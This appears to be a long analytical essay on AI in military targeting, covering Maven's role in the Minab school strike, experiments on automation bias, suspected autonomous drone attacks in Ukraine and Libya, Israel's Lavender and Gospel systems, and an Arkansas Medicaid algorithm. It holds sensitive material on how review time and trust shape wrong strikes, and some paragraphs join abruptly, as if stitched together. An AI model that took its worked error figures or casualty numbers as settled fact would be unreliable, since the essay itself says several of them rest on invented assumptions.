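Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the problem is how the Pentagon decides what to attack, whether or not it uses software to do so.

Crootof's case rests on what the Pentagon already knew. American forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. In her view, the operators in both strikes read ambiguous information as confirming that they had a lawful target. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification accounted for half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. From 2022 the Pentagon responded with a formal policy, about 166 new staff and a plan that included using AI to lower the risk. It abandoned the effort under Hegseth.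 A 90% cut from 166 would leave about 17 people, consistent with the officials' figure of fewer than 20. To Crootof, Minab looks like the kind of mistake the programme was meant to prevent.

She thinks AI can still do harm, because although bad data leads to bad targets with or without it, AI produces them faster and people trust them more. She argues that a human in the loop does not solve the problem, because of automation bias. She also blames the Aegis system for labelling Iran Air Flight 655 a fighter. The military's own investigation does not support this, but her argument does not depend on the example.

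The best reply is that the Pentagon is to blame but the software is still part of the explanation. The Pentagon adopted Maven to change how it chose targets, above all to choose them faster. The Guardian essay, much like Woodcock and Dorsey, argues that people form their judgments during the delays that such software removes. The essay calls these delays "friction", after Clausewitz.

The essay's historical example is Igloo White, an American operation of the late 1960s that scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail to guide air attacks on trucks. The sensors could not tell a truck from an ox cart, and the North Vietnamese fooled them with recordings and animals. The operation still reported 46,000 trucks destroyed, more than other estimates could support. Staff who count what their system produces can go on for years without learning that the targets are wrong. The building at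 Minab, by contrast, was exactly where the record put it, but a count of 1,000 targets hit in a day is also a poor measure of success because it doesn't show whether they were the right targets.

Palantir is a military contractor, and Crootof points out that such contractors do not bear the cost of defects in their products. She concludes that the public cannot rely on companies to prevent harm and must look to the Pentagon. But her point could equally mean that Palantir needs stronger reasons to prevent harm. Palantir reportedly added a check on old intelligence to Maven within months of the strike, so perhaps it could have done so earlier.

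Crootof seems to be right that the Pentagon is to blame. It was responsible for the analyst's stranded note, the staff cuts and the deadline, and each would have been dangerous even with paper lists. Her title implies a choice between the Pentagon and AI, but the evidence does not require one, since software can be a cause without being at fault. If the Pentagon took her advice and redesigned how it makes decisions, it would have to start with how its officers use Maven.

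### Whether better software would have caught the error

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, which is almost the opposite of the early speculation. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel and read far more public material than an analyst can. The wall, the separate entrance and the business listing could all be found in those sources.

This is plausible, but a person had already spotted the changes in 2019, so detection was not the first failure. A program that read only the main database would have repeated the error there, however good its model was. Central Command lacked a connection between two systems, or a rule that someone must look beyond the target's own record before a strike.

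Image comparison also has limits. It can show a new wall, but a wall inside a military compound may only mean better security. Even the football pitch was not conclusive, since the Guard's compound had its own gym and sports field. The website would have been much better evidence, and a person could have found it in minutes with an internet search.

A comparison tool would also have created work for staff. If, for example, one in five of 1,000 listed sites had visibly changed since its last update, the tool would have flagged 200, and someone would have had to find out which were now schools or clinics. Central Command had one civilian-harm specialist left. Under the same deadline, staff might have learned to dismiss most of the flags.

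Palantir's changes to Maven are the nearest thing to a test. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the software now re-examines the intelligence behind a target, checks for reasons to disqualify it, and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it has already caught some anomalies, but the account does not include how many, whether any was a protected building, or how many bad entries the new check missed. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. That figure is for a different task, but it is a reason not to assume that the new check works well. Shabibi's study of Somalia also found no sign that early Maven had reduced harm.

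A program that searched public sources for every target by default would very likely have found this school, as would a clerk with a web browser. If an officer had acted on the result, the children would probably have lived. The new check also suggests that before the strike Maven did not do what some of the staff expected of it.

### Which tests the strike meets

The strike does not meet Test 2, which requires a weapon that used machine learning to choose its own target. In every account, the Tomahawks flew to coordinates that Central Command had set beforehand. The New Indian Express notes that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school.

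The strike probably meets Test 3, under which software proposes a target and a person approves the attack. The officials say the site was among Maven's recommendations for the first day, and a commander must approve the launch of a planned Tomahawk strike. The officials are unnamed, but they have access to the inquiry and spoke about this building in particular. Their account is therefore better evidence than there is for Maven's part in the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, where officials spoke only of the night's targets as a whole.

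Maven's recommendation seems to have contributed to the deaths, but nobody has shown that it was a but-for cause. People had put the site in the database, and the Guard's navy was a priority whatever Maven produced. Planners with paper lists would quite possibly have chosen the same compound, and the school with it. Making the list by hand used to take hours, but a military choosing the date of its own attack has time for that. But a slower staff might have prepared fewer targets and left out a minor building at the edge of a base.

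Test 4 comes closest to what the officials mean by "overreliance". They describe the misplaced trust, and a proper check would very probably have prevented the deaths, because anyone who seriously searched public sources would have found a school.

The officials do not identify a check that somebody skipped or hurried because the software was supposed to have done it. The best-documented gap is the lack of a civilian-harm review, which they attribute to staff cuts and a decision about planning, not to trust in Maven. A reviewer might have seen no warning beside the Minab entry and so not asked for new images to be compared with old ones. If that happened, the strike meets Test 4, and trust in the software may well have been a but-for cause. But reviewers working from a bad record against a deadline could have made the same mistake even if they expected nothing from Maven.

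## Experiments and test data on human approval of machine recommendations

How much misplaced trust in software mattered at Minab depends on how reviewers respond when the software is wrong. Nobody can rerun the Minab review, but researchers can give people bad advice from a computer and count how often they accept it.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise with soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps at a command post in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images, selected a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm its choice. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers formally made the decision, since they could have refused. But if they would have approved a school bus just as readily, the program in effect chose the target. Approval is a real check only if the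 person would probably have refused a wrong target, so the most useful experiments are those in which the machine is sometimes wrong.

### Civilians with little to go on

The largest of these experiments had about 9,000 participants, roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds a teammate then offered an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its opinion was right.

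Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and so contradicted them about half the time, which means they changed their answer in up to 46% of disagreements. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

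But changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. In practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, or 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Someone that unsure has good reason to listen to a teammate. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people want help than of whether a trained analyst would approve a bad target.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found even more deference. In the first experiment, 135 people watched eight images flash past, each marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. It had warned them it could be wrong, but they did not know its responses were random. They then answered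 again and chose whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, even though the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend to model how the military identifies targets. After the symbol disappeared, participants had nothing left to check, and they rated their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100. An officer with recent images, an internet connection and time to use them can do much better, but one who has only the software's summary and half a minute is in a position more like the participants'.

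### Cadets and serving soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of all rounds with algorithmic advice, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

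Those percentages understate the problem because they include rounds with right advice, which were about half the total. After adjustment for practice scores and other differences, cadets gave up a right answer in an estimated 8.3% of the rounds with wrong advice, and the public in 18.2%. In some of those rounds, participants had no right answer to give up because they had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. If both groups were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), cadets gave up a right answer about one time in ten when the algorithm contradicted it, and the public about one time in three.

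Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust was the more common error. The 45% figure is probably misleading. Its denominator appears to include every easy round with algorithmic advice, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations to reach it. More likely, the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

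Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A supplier's unsupported claim of reliability might influence cadets in the same way.

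The cadets did better than the public, which is encouraging, but training may not be the reason. They took the survey three years after the public did and knew more about AI. They were also volunteers in their early twenties, and the task was far simpler than deciding whether a building belongs on a target list.

The study with the most military participants is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came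 from software, especially if many bystanders were at risk. Giving participants more detail removed the difference, and the researchers found no automation bias.

The lower approval rate for software is the best evidence against the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but it does not show that people can tell the software's good proposals from its bad ones. Someone who refused one target in five at random would also look cautious. The participants also knew they were in a study, where nobody was waiting for the next target.

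Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether labels on a video affect the decision to shoot, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They showed 12 clips to each of 81 Australian officer cadets, who acted as gunners protecting a patrol. Some clips had boxes and labels imitating a computer-vision system, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to whether cadets fired correctly, but with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

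These results are compatible if people rely on a machine mainly when they cannot check its answer. The Australians could see the person on the screen, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but it fits the results better than a general tendency to trust or distrust computers. It also suggests that human approval is least effective as a check when software is most useful, which is when it finds things that nobody on the staff has seen.

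### What changes when the work is real

Expertise probably reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews studies from several fields and counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Much of the evidence for the bias came from online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the result. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did work resembling their own jobs.

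Targeting staff are experts, but their working conditions could make them less careful than experiments suggest. In the aircraft and robot experiments, the machine was wrong half the time. A fielded system may be wrong far less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. A reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations expects the next one to be good too. Patriot crews learned to trust their system over years, whereas the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes.

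Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology. A survey of individual judgment would not detect this.

The experiments show that human supervision can fail badly when people have little independent information. They do not establish the broader claim by Americans for Responsible Innovation that supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions". None of them reproduces a long shift spent approving mostly good targets.

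### Maven's accuracy and what it measured

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times was still citing these figures in March 2026, and no newer official figure seems to be public. Palantir has changed the software a great deal since the data was published, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how Maven performed in Iran.

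A system's confidence score can't replace testing its accuracy. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data.

Even perfect object recognition would not establish that an attack is lawful. A vision model can correctly label a structure "building" when it is now a school. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and military targets, take precautions, and judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, an article by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, examines how cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort the oversight of such judgments.

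Cadets in the Australian experiment were told that civilians in the area carried weapons and that they could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. A correct "rifle" label was therefore not enough to decide whether to shoot.

### How review time affects the number of wrong strikes

A simple calculation illustrates how the speed of approval can affect the number of mistaken strikes. Suppose staff list 1,000 targets for one day and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. Suppose also that reviewers catch half of the remaining errors with every ten minutes they spend on each target. Both assumptions are invented, and the calculation also assumes that US forces strike every target that passes review.

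| Review time per target | Reviewer-hours needed | Errors caught | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 1.3 | 18.7 |
| 20 seconds | 6 | 0.5 | 19.5 |

Cutting the review from 30 minutes to 10 quadruples the number of wrong strikes. A review shorter than about a minute lets nearly all the errors through. If only 1% of entries were wrong, the number of wrong strikes would halve at every review length, but shortening the review would still increase it by the same proportion.

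The last row uses the 20 seconds reported for some Israeli approvals in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals in seconds were probably wrong, so the row is best treated as an extreme case. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but not to investigate a building's history.

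Wrong strikes can increase faster than the number of targets. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's report that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check was eroding. Suppose 20 reviewers work ten hours each. With 1,000 targets, they have 12 minutes for each one and let about nine errors through. With 5,000 targets, they have 2.4 minutes for each one and let about 85 of the 100 errors through, which leads to almost ten times as many wrong strikes.

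Automation bias would make this worse. If reviewers who trust the software do only half the checking they otherwise would, a ten-minute review is only as effective as a five-minute one, and the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 14.

More review time would not catch every error. Suppose half of the wrong entries look correct in every source the reviewers consult, as an old record of a base might. Reviewers would then miss those ten errors however long they took, and at 30 minutes per target they would miss more than 11 in total. Reviewers therefore need different sources to check, as well as more time than the rushed review before the Minab strike allowed.

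Rosen says software in Gaza added targets that staff previously would not have had time to put on the list. Even perfect human review would not prevent this, because, as Shereshevsky points out, all of those targets could be lawful. In his illustration, people might identify 100 targets in a year while software produces 50 a day. He presents the argument as theoretical and accepts that states might pursue widespread destruction without the software.

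### The case for machine checks

Software can also improve review. Holbrook and colleagues accept that AI advice may save lives where the AI outperforms people, and Shereshevsky says it may help distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. Software can help even when it is less accurate than people. If Maven finds 60% of objects and analysts find 84%, and their misses are unrelated, together they would miss 6.4%, compared with 16% for analysts alone. But bad weather and camouflage hinder both, so their misses probably overlap. Staff would also have to sort out false alarms.

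The same reasoning applies to a check that looks for reasons to remove a target, like the one Palantir has reportedly added. In the 1,000-target example, a program that caught 60% of the wrong entries before review would leave eight wrong entries. A ten-minute human review would then reduce these to four. If staff trusted the program enough to cut their review to one minute, about 7.5 wrong strikes would remain, still fewer than the ten expected from a ten-minute human review alone.

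So software can reduce errors overall even if people review less carefully. On these assumptions, the program must catch at least 46% of wrong entries to make up for cutting human review from ten minutes to one. If staff cut their review that much and the program caught only 20%, about 15 errors would get through, more than without the program. The argument between supporters and critics of machine checks therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has published for Maven: how many bad targets the software catches, and how much less carefully people look once they have it.

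An experiment could measure how often staff approve wrong targets and how often they reject valid ones. Experienced targeting staff would review real target folders for which the researchers already knew the correct answers, including a few that should be rejected. The researchers would randomly assign each folder to be reviewed with no software, with a recommendation, or with a recommendation and a machine check, and would vary the time allowed. The trial would need to last for days, with errors as rare as they are in real work, so that staff had time to become complacent.

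Such a trial needs many reviews when errors are rare, which may be one reason researchers so often use advice that is wrong half the time. Each group would need about 93 wrong targets to distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 70% one by the usual statistical standards. If 2% of folders were wrong, that would mean about 4,650 reviews per group, or 775 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty officers could do that in a working week, although differences between officers would require somewhat more reviews. The Pentagon could arrange this, though it would be difficult for a university.

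## Wreckage, testimony and UN reports from other wars

Human review cannot catch a mistake when a weapon attacks without anyone's approval. Most of the public evidence about such attacks comes from other countries' wars. The best-documented case so far is a Russian drone attack on a Ukrainian city in July 2026.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, less than 20 kilometres from the front. It failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

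In August the New York Times reported that nobody had been steering the drone and that software had chosen its final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the investigation's evidence, which came from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia mass-produces. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

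The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, which rules out a remote pilot. But *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that this does not prove software chose the target, because a drone can follow a programmed route without a radio link.

Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run a vision model on board. These made it possible for the drone to recognise targets, but they might have been there only for navigation. The V2U, an earlier Russian drone with the same computer, navigates by comparing its camera's pictures with stored images of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

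The recovered code is the most important evidence. The Russians had not encrypted the module, so the experts could read the terrain images and the code. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. By their account, the operators chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there, but the software would then choose which object to hit, and nobody could see that choice or stop it.

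It is less clear which drone the code came from. Meduza reports that officials read the module of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions modules from "this attack" and from intact test drones, but the group had about six drones, so the modules from the attack could have come from a different wreck. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the minicomputers were in the wreckage of other drones. The New York Times reporters saw two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia identified the module from their photographs. If the code came only from drones like those, it shows what this kind of Molniya could do, but the one that killed three people might have carried different software.

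Ukrainian specialists had described these drones before the deaths. On July 3 the Ukrainian news site DSnews reported a warning from the electronic-warfare expert Serhii Beskrestnov that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. Beskrestnov advises Ukraine's president, so he is not neutral, but he had no deaths to explain when he gave the warning. He also says that Russia used AI-driven V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May (Gwara Media, 2026).

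No one has independently confirmed the incident. Russia had not publicly acknowledged it when Gizmodo covered it, and the Ukrainian site Irtafax says Reuters could not verify the reports that Russia had used such drones. The Straits Times' *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones* quotes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, telling the Human Rights Council on September 7 that he was "horrified by reports" of the three deaths. He dated them to August, when the news came out, rather than to July. That suggests he was relying on press coverage, so his statement adds no evidence. Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit* notes that The Guardian reported only one death, and that senior UN and Red Cross officials declined to comment on the case in August.

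Even so, this is much better evidence than anonymous testimony. Named people, including Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, have described physical objects that reporters could partly inspect. The main weakness is that nearly all of these people are on one side of the war.

### Why an expert called it the first documented case

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone using fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said this would be the case if the findings hold up.

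Her claim is narrower than some headlines. Both armies already use machine vision on a large scale, but mainly to keep a drone locked onto something an operator has chosen. In contrast, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes V2Us selecting targets independently in battle, and captured ones without the parts needed for operator control. Russia had been using the V2U in combat since February 2025, about 17 months before the Zaporizhzhia attack. It may well have killed people in that time, but nobody had publicly traced a death to one.

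*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) gives a broader version of the claim, reporting that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. This version is harder to support because it includes soldiers, and investigators seldom examine how a particular soldier died at the front.

### What the missed target changes

The drone did not hit the object it was probably aiming for, but Test 2 requires only that the weapon chose what to attack, not that it chose the person who died. If the Ukrainian account is correct, the deaths at Zaporizhzhia therefore meet the test as worded.

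But nobody has reported a log of what the software chose on that flight. The claim that it chose the propane tanks is an inference from the code and the direction of the dive. The drone may have hit the building while still following its programmed route, before the software had chosen a target.

Even if the software had picked a tank, that choice may have had little to do with the deaths. The drone failed at flying past a building, not at recognising an object. A drone flying the same path to stored coordinates in the middle of the station might have hit the same wall. A pilot with a live picture would have had a chance to see the building and climb. The deaths therefore depended more clearly on the lack of a pilot than on the software's choice of target.

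The operators' part in the attack also makes it less certain that the drone was autonomous. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one named petrol station count as a specific group of targets under the Pentagon's directive, so the drone was only semi-autonomous and its software just chose where to hit the group. The counterargument is that a station also has pumps, vehicles and people, and the operators could not know which object the drone would attack. This counterargument is stronger if the drone was trained to recognise several kinds of target rather than only propane tanks. Rzeczpospolita reports that local services listed fuel pumps as well as tanks among the targets of these Russian tests, which supports treating the drone as autonomous.

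Zaporizhzhia probably meets Test 2, but the machine did not pick out a person to kill. It does not meet Test 3, because nobody approved the attack after the software selected the target.

The city's defenders have acted as if the Ukrainian account were correct. Tom's Hardware reports that they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

### Ukraine's "Terminator" test

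A Ukrainian test from 2024 comes closer to what people usually fear, though the evidence for it is weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who supplied the technology, described it to New Scientist in June 2026 at a Ukrainian embassy press event. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account that Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He said the drones searched for targets and attacked them with no link to an operator, in a mode where "everything it sees will be killed."

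According to TSN, a Ukrainian news service, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before the mode switched on. Nobody could watch what they did, so the unit afterwards sent piloted drones to inspect the area. The unit concluded that the ten drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy was not present and did not name the unit. Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about the test.

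If the account is true, it meets Test 2 more clearly than Zaporizhzhia does, because people chose only an area and the software found the soldiers. But the deaths are an inference. This was an active front with artillery and many other drones, and nobody can tell from bodies in a field which weapon killed them. Pictures of the same ground from just before the test would help, but no report mentions any. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, and a claim that his software kills whatever it finds could attract buyers. But he had some reason to keep quiet, since officials at the same event said Ukraine bans using AI in the final stage of an attack.

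Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that such weapons may leave little forensic evidence, because without a data link there may be no operator logs or video. This fits Kokhanovskyy's account. The drones at Zaporizhzhia also lacked a link, but investigators still learned a good deal from them. Some had failed to explode, the Russians had not encrypted the computers, and the wreckage fell in a city that Ukraine controlled. If any of these had been different, the case might be no better documented than Kokhanovskyy's.

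### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo for the Security Council, made an earlier claim of this kind. It wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from government forces in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive and crashes into its target.

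The panel said these weapons could attack without a data connection to the operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability. Two months later, many news reports presented the passage as describing the first time a robot had killed someone without a human making the decision.

The panel had not established that. It listed the Kargu-2 among several weapons used in the pursuit, without distinguishing what each had done. It identified no victim of a Kargu-2 and did not say how it knew that anyone had switched on an autonomous mode. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the drone's machine learning and image processing, but after the headlines its chief executive said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had a commercial reason to make both claims.

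The panel's photographs of Kargu-2 wreckage from Libya are good evidence that someone used the weapon there. But an operator can also fly a Kargu-2 by radio, and a wreck with a working antenna looks much the same either way. The Zaporizhzhia evidence is stronger on this point because the missing antennas rule out a human pilot, even without a record of the settings. For Libya, establishing how the drone was flown would require its memory, the ground station's logs or a witness from the unit.

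The Libyan case therefore cannot count under Test 2 on present evidence. It doesn't count under Test 3 either, because no account describes software proposing a target that a person then approved. It is still possible that a Kargu-2 killed a soldier autonomously in 2020, six years before Zaporizhzhia.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender and the Gospel

The main evidence from Gaza is testimony about software that advises people. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved with AI used for targeting.

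The officers described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army trained it on information about known militants, and it then searched for people with similar features, such as being in a chat group with a militant or changing phones often. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. A second program alerted staff when a marked man entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him.

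These officers said that staff checked a sample of Lavender's output by hand and found it about 90% accurate, and that the army then let them adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers also said that commanders allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. Nobody has published how many of those the army attacked. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

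The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. The evidence that the army uses it is better, because the army has said so. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview later that year that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. He said the air force attacked half of them.

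The army rejected much of the account of Lavender, saying it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently to check that it meets the legal conditions for attack.

This dispute is partly about words, since one person could call a program that combines phone records with lists of known militants a database, and another could call it a prediction system. But the army's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant is hard to accept. Abraham cites a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a program that found dangerous people by their resemblance to known ones. The same officer said that people still made the decisions.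 The army's claim about independent checks is harder to assess. Six officers cannot describe every unit's practice, and Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that targets were approved in seconds. However, an order to check each target does not prove that tired staff obeyed it.

If the officers are right, deaths in Gaza meet Test 3 on a far larger scale than in any other known case. Even if analysts checked every target properly, as the army says, the deaths meet the test so long as the software proposed some of the people or buildings the army attacked. Kochavi's remarks make that very likely for the Gospel. The army's reply matters more for judging how much the deaths depended on the software. If officers did approve names in 20 seconds, the choice of targets depended almost entirely on Lavender. Neither system meets Test 2, because people approved the attacks and aircrews or drone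 operators carried them out.

However, this evidence covers a whole campaign and includes no file linking a named victim to a Lavender score. Unnamed officials have described that kind of link for Maven and the Minab school.

### American weapons that could choose their own targets

US forces have weapons with some of these abilities. The LRASM anti-ship missile can search an area and recognise a ship, though the Pentagon treats it as semi-autonomous because people select the target before launch. The Switchblade, a small drone that circles until it attacks (a loitering munition), sends video to an operator, who picks the target and can call off the attack. Anduril describes its Altius drone similarly.

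The LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, is harder to classify. Central Command announced in December 2025 that it had sent a squadron of them to the Middle East, and described them as designed to operate autonomously. It used them against Iran from the first day of the 2026 war. "Autonomously" may mean only that the drone flies to stored coordinates without a pilot, in which case people chose the target. No public evidence seems to show that a LUCAS has picked a target by itself.

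No public source seems to document an American weapon using machine learning to select its own target in 2025 or 2026, let alone killing anyone that way. According to Small Wars Journal, AI currently helps American forces detect, identify or rank targets, and a person makes the final decision to attack. This describes policy and cannot establish how a unit set a particular weapon on a particular day. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons, which Gizmodo presumes had to do with the attacks on Iran, was about what a supplier would permit. It suggests that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option open, not that anyone had used it.

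The lack of evidence is a weak reason to conclude that no such death has happened. Kokhanovskyy's test stayed out of the news for two years, and Maven's reported part in the Barisha attack for more than six. Most people killed by US weapons die far from any laboratory, and nobody outside the military investigates the death of an enemy fighter in detail. American weapons with a radio link would present the same problem as the Kargu-2, because the wreckage would not show whether an operator had used the link. The Pentagon could check its own records, but its civilian-harm assessments have not covered this question.

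The lack of reports is still some evidence that no such death occurred. Iran had good reason to display an American drone that chose its own targets, and some of the officials who spoke about Minab might have spoken about this too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone had thought there was a 10% chance that such a death occurred in these two years, and a 40% chance that it would have become public by now if it had. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate from 10% to about 6%. It should fall much further only for someone confident that the news would have come out.

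## Deaths linked to algorithms in civil government

The main difficulty with American weapons is finding out what the software did. Lawsuits and audits have often established this for American welfare and health agencies, but hardly anyone has investigated whether people died. Test 5 requires both a harmful decision by an agency's algorithm and a death that resulted from it. There is good evidence of such decisions in several states, but very little evidence that they led to deaths.

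### Home care in Arkansas

States run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, partly with federal money. In Arkansas it pays for aides who help disabled and frail elderly people wash, eat and get out of bed. Nurses used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help each person received until January 2016, when the state merged two programmes into one called ARChoices. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials approved the merger on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an "objective tool".

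Under the new system, a nurse asked 286 questions and typed in the answers. An algorithm sorted the person into a level of need, and each level came with a standard number of hours of help. The Guardian's *What happened when a 'wildly irrational' algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) reports that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and cannot use her hands, had her help cut from eight hours a day to about four. The assessor told her that this was what the computer showed.

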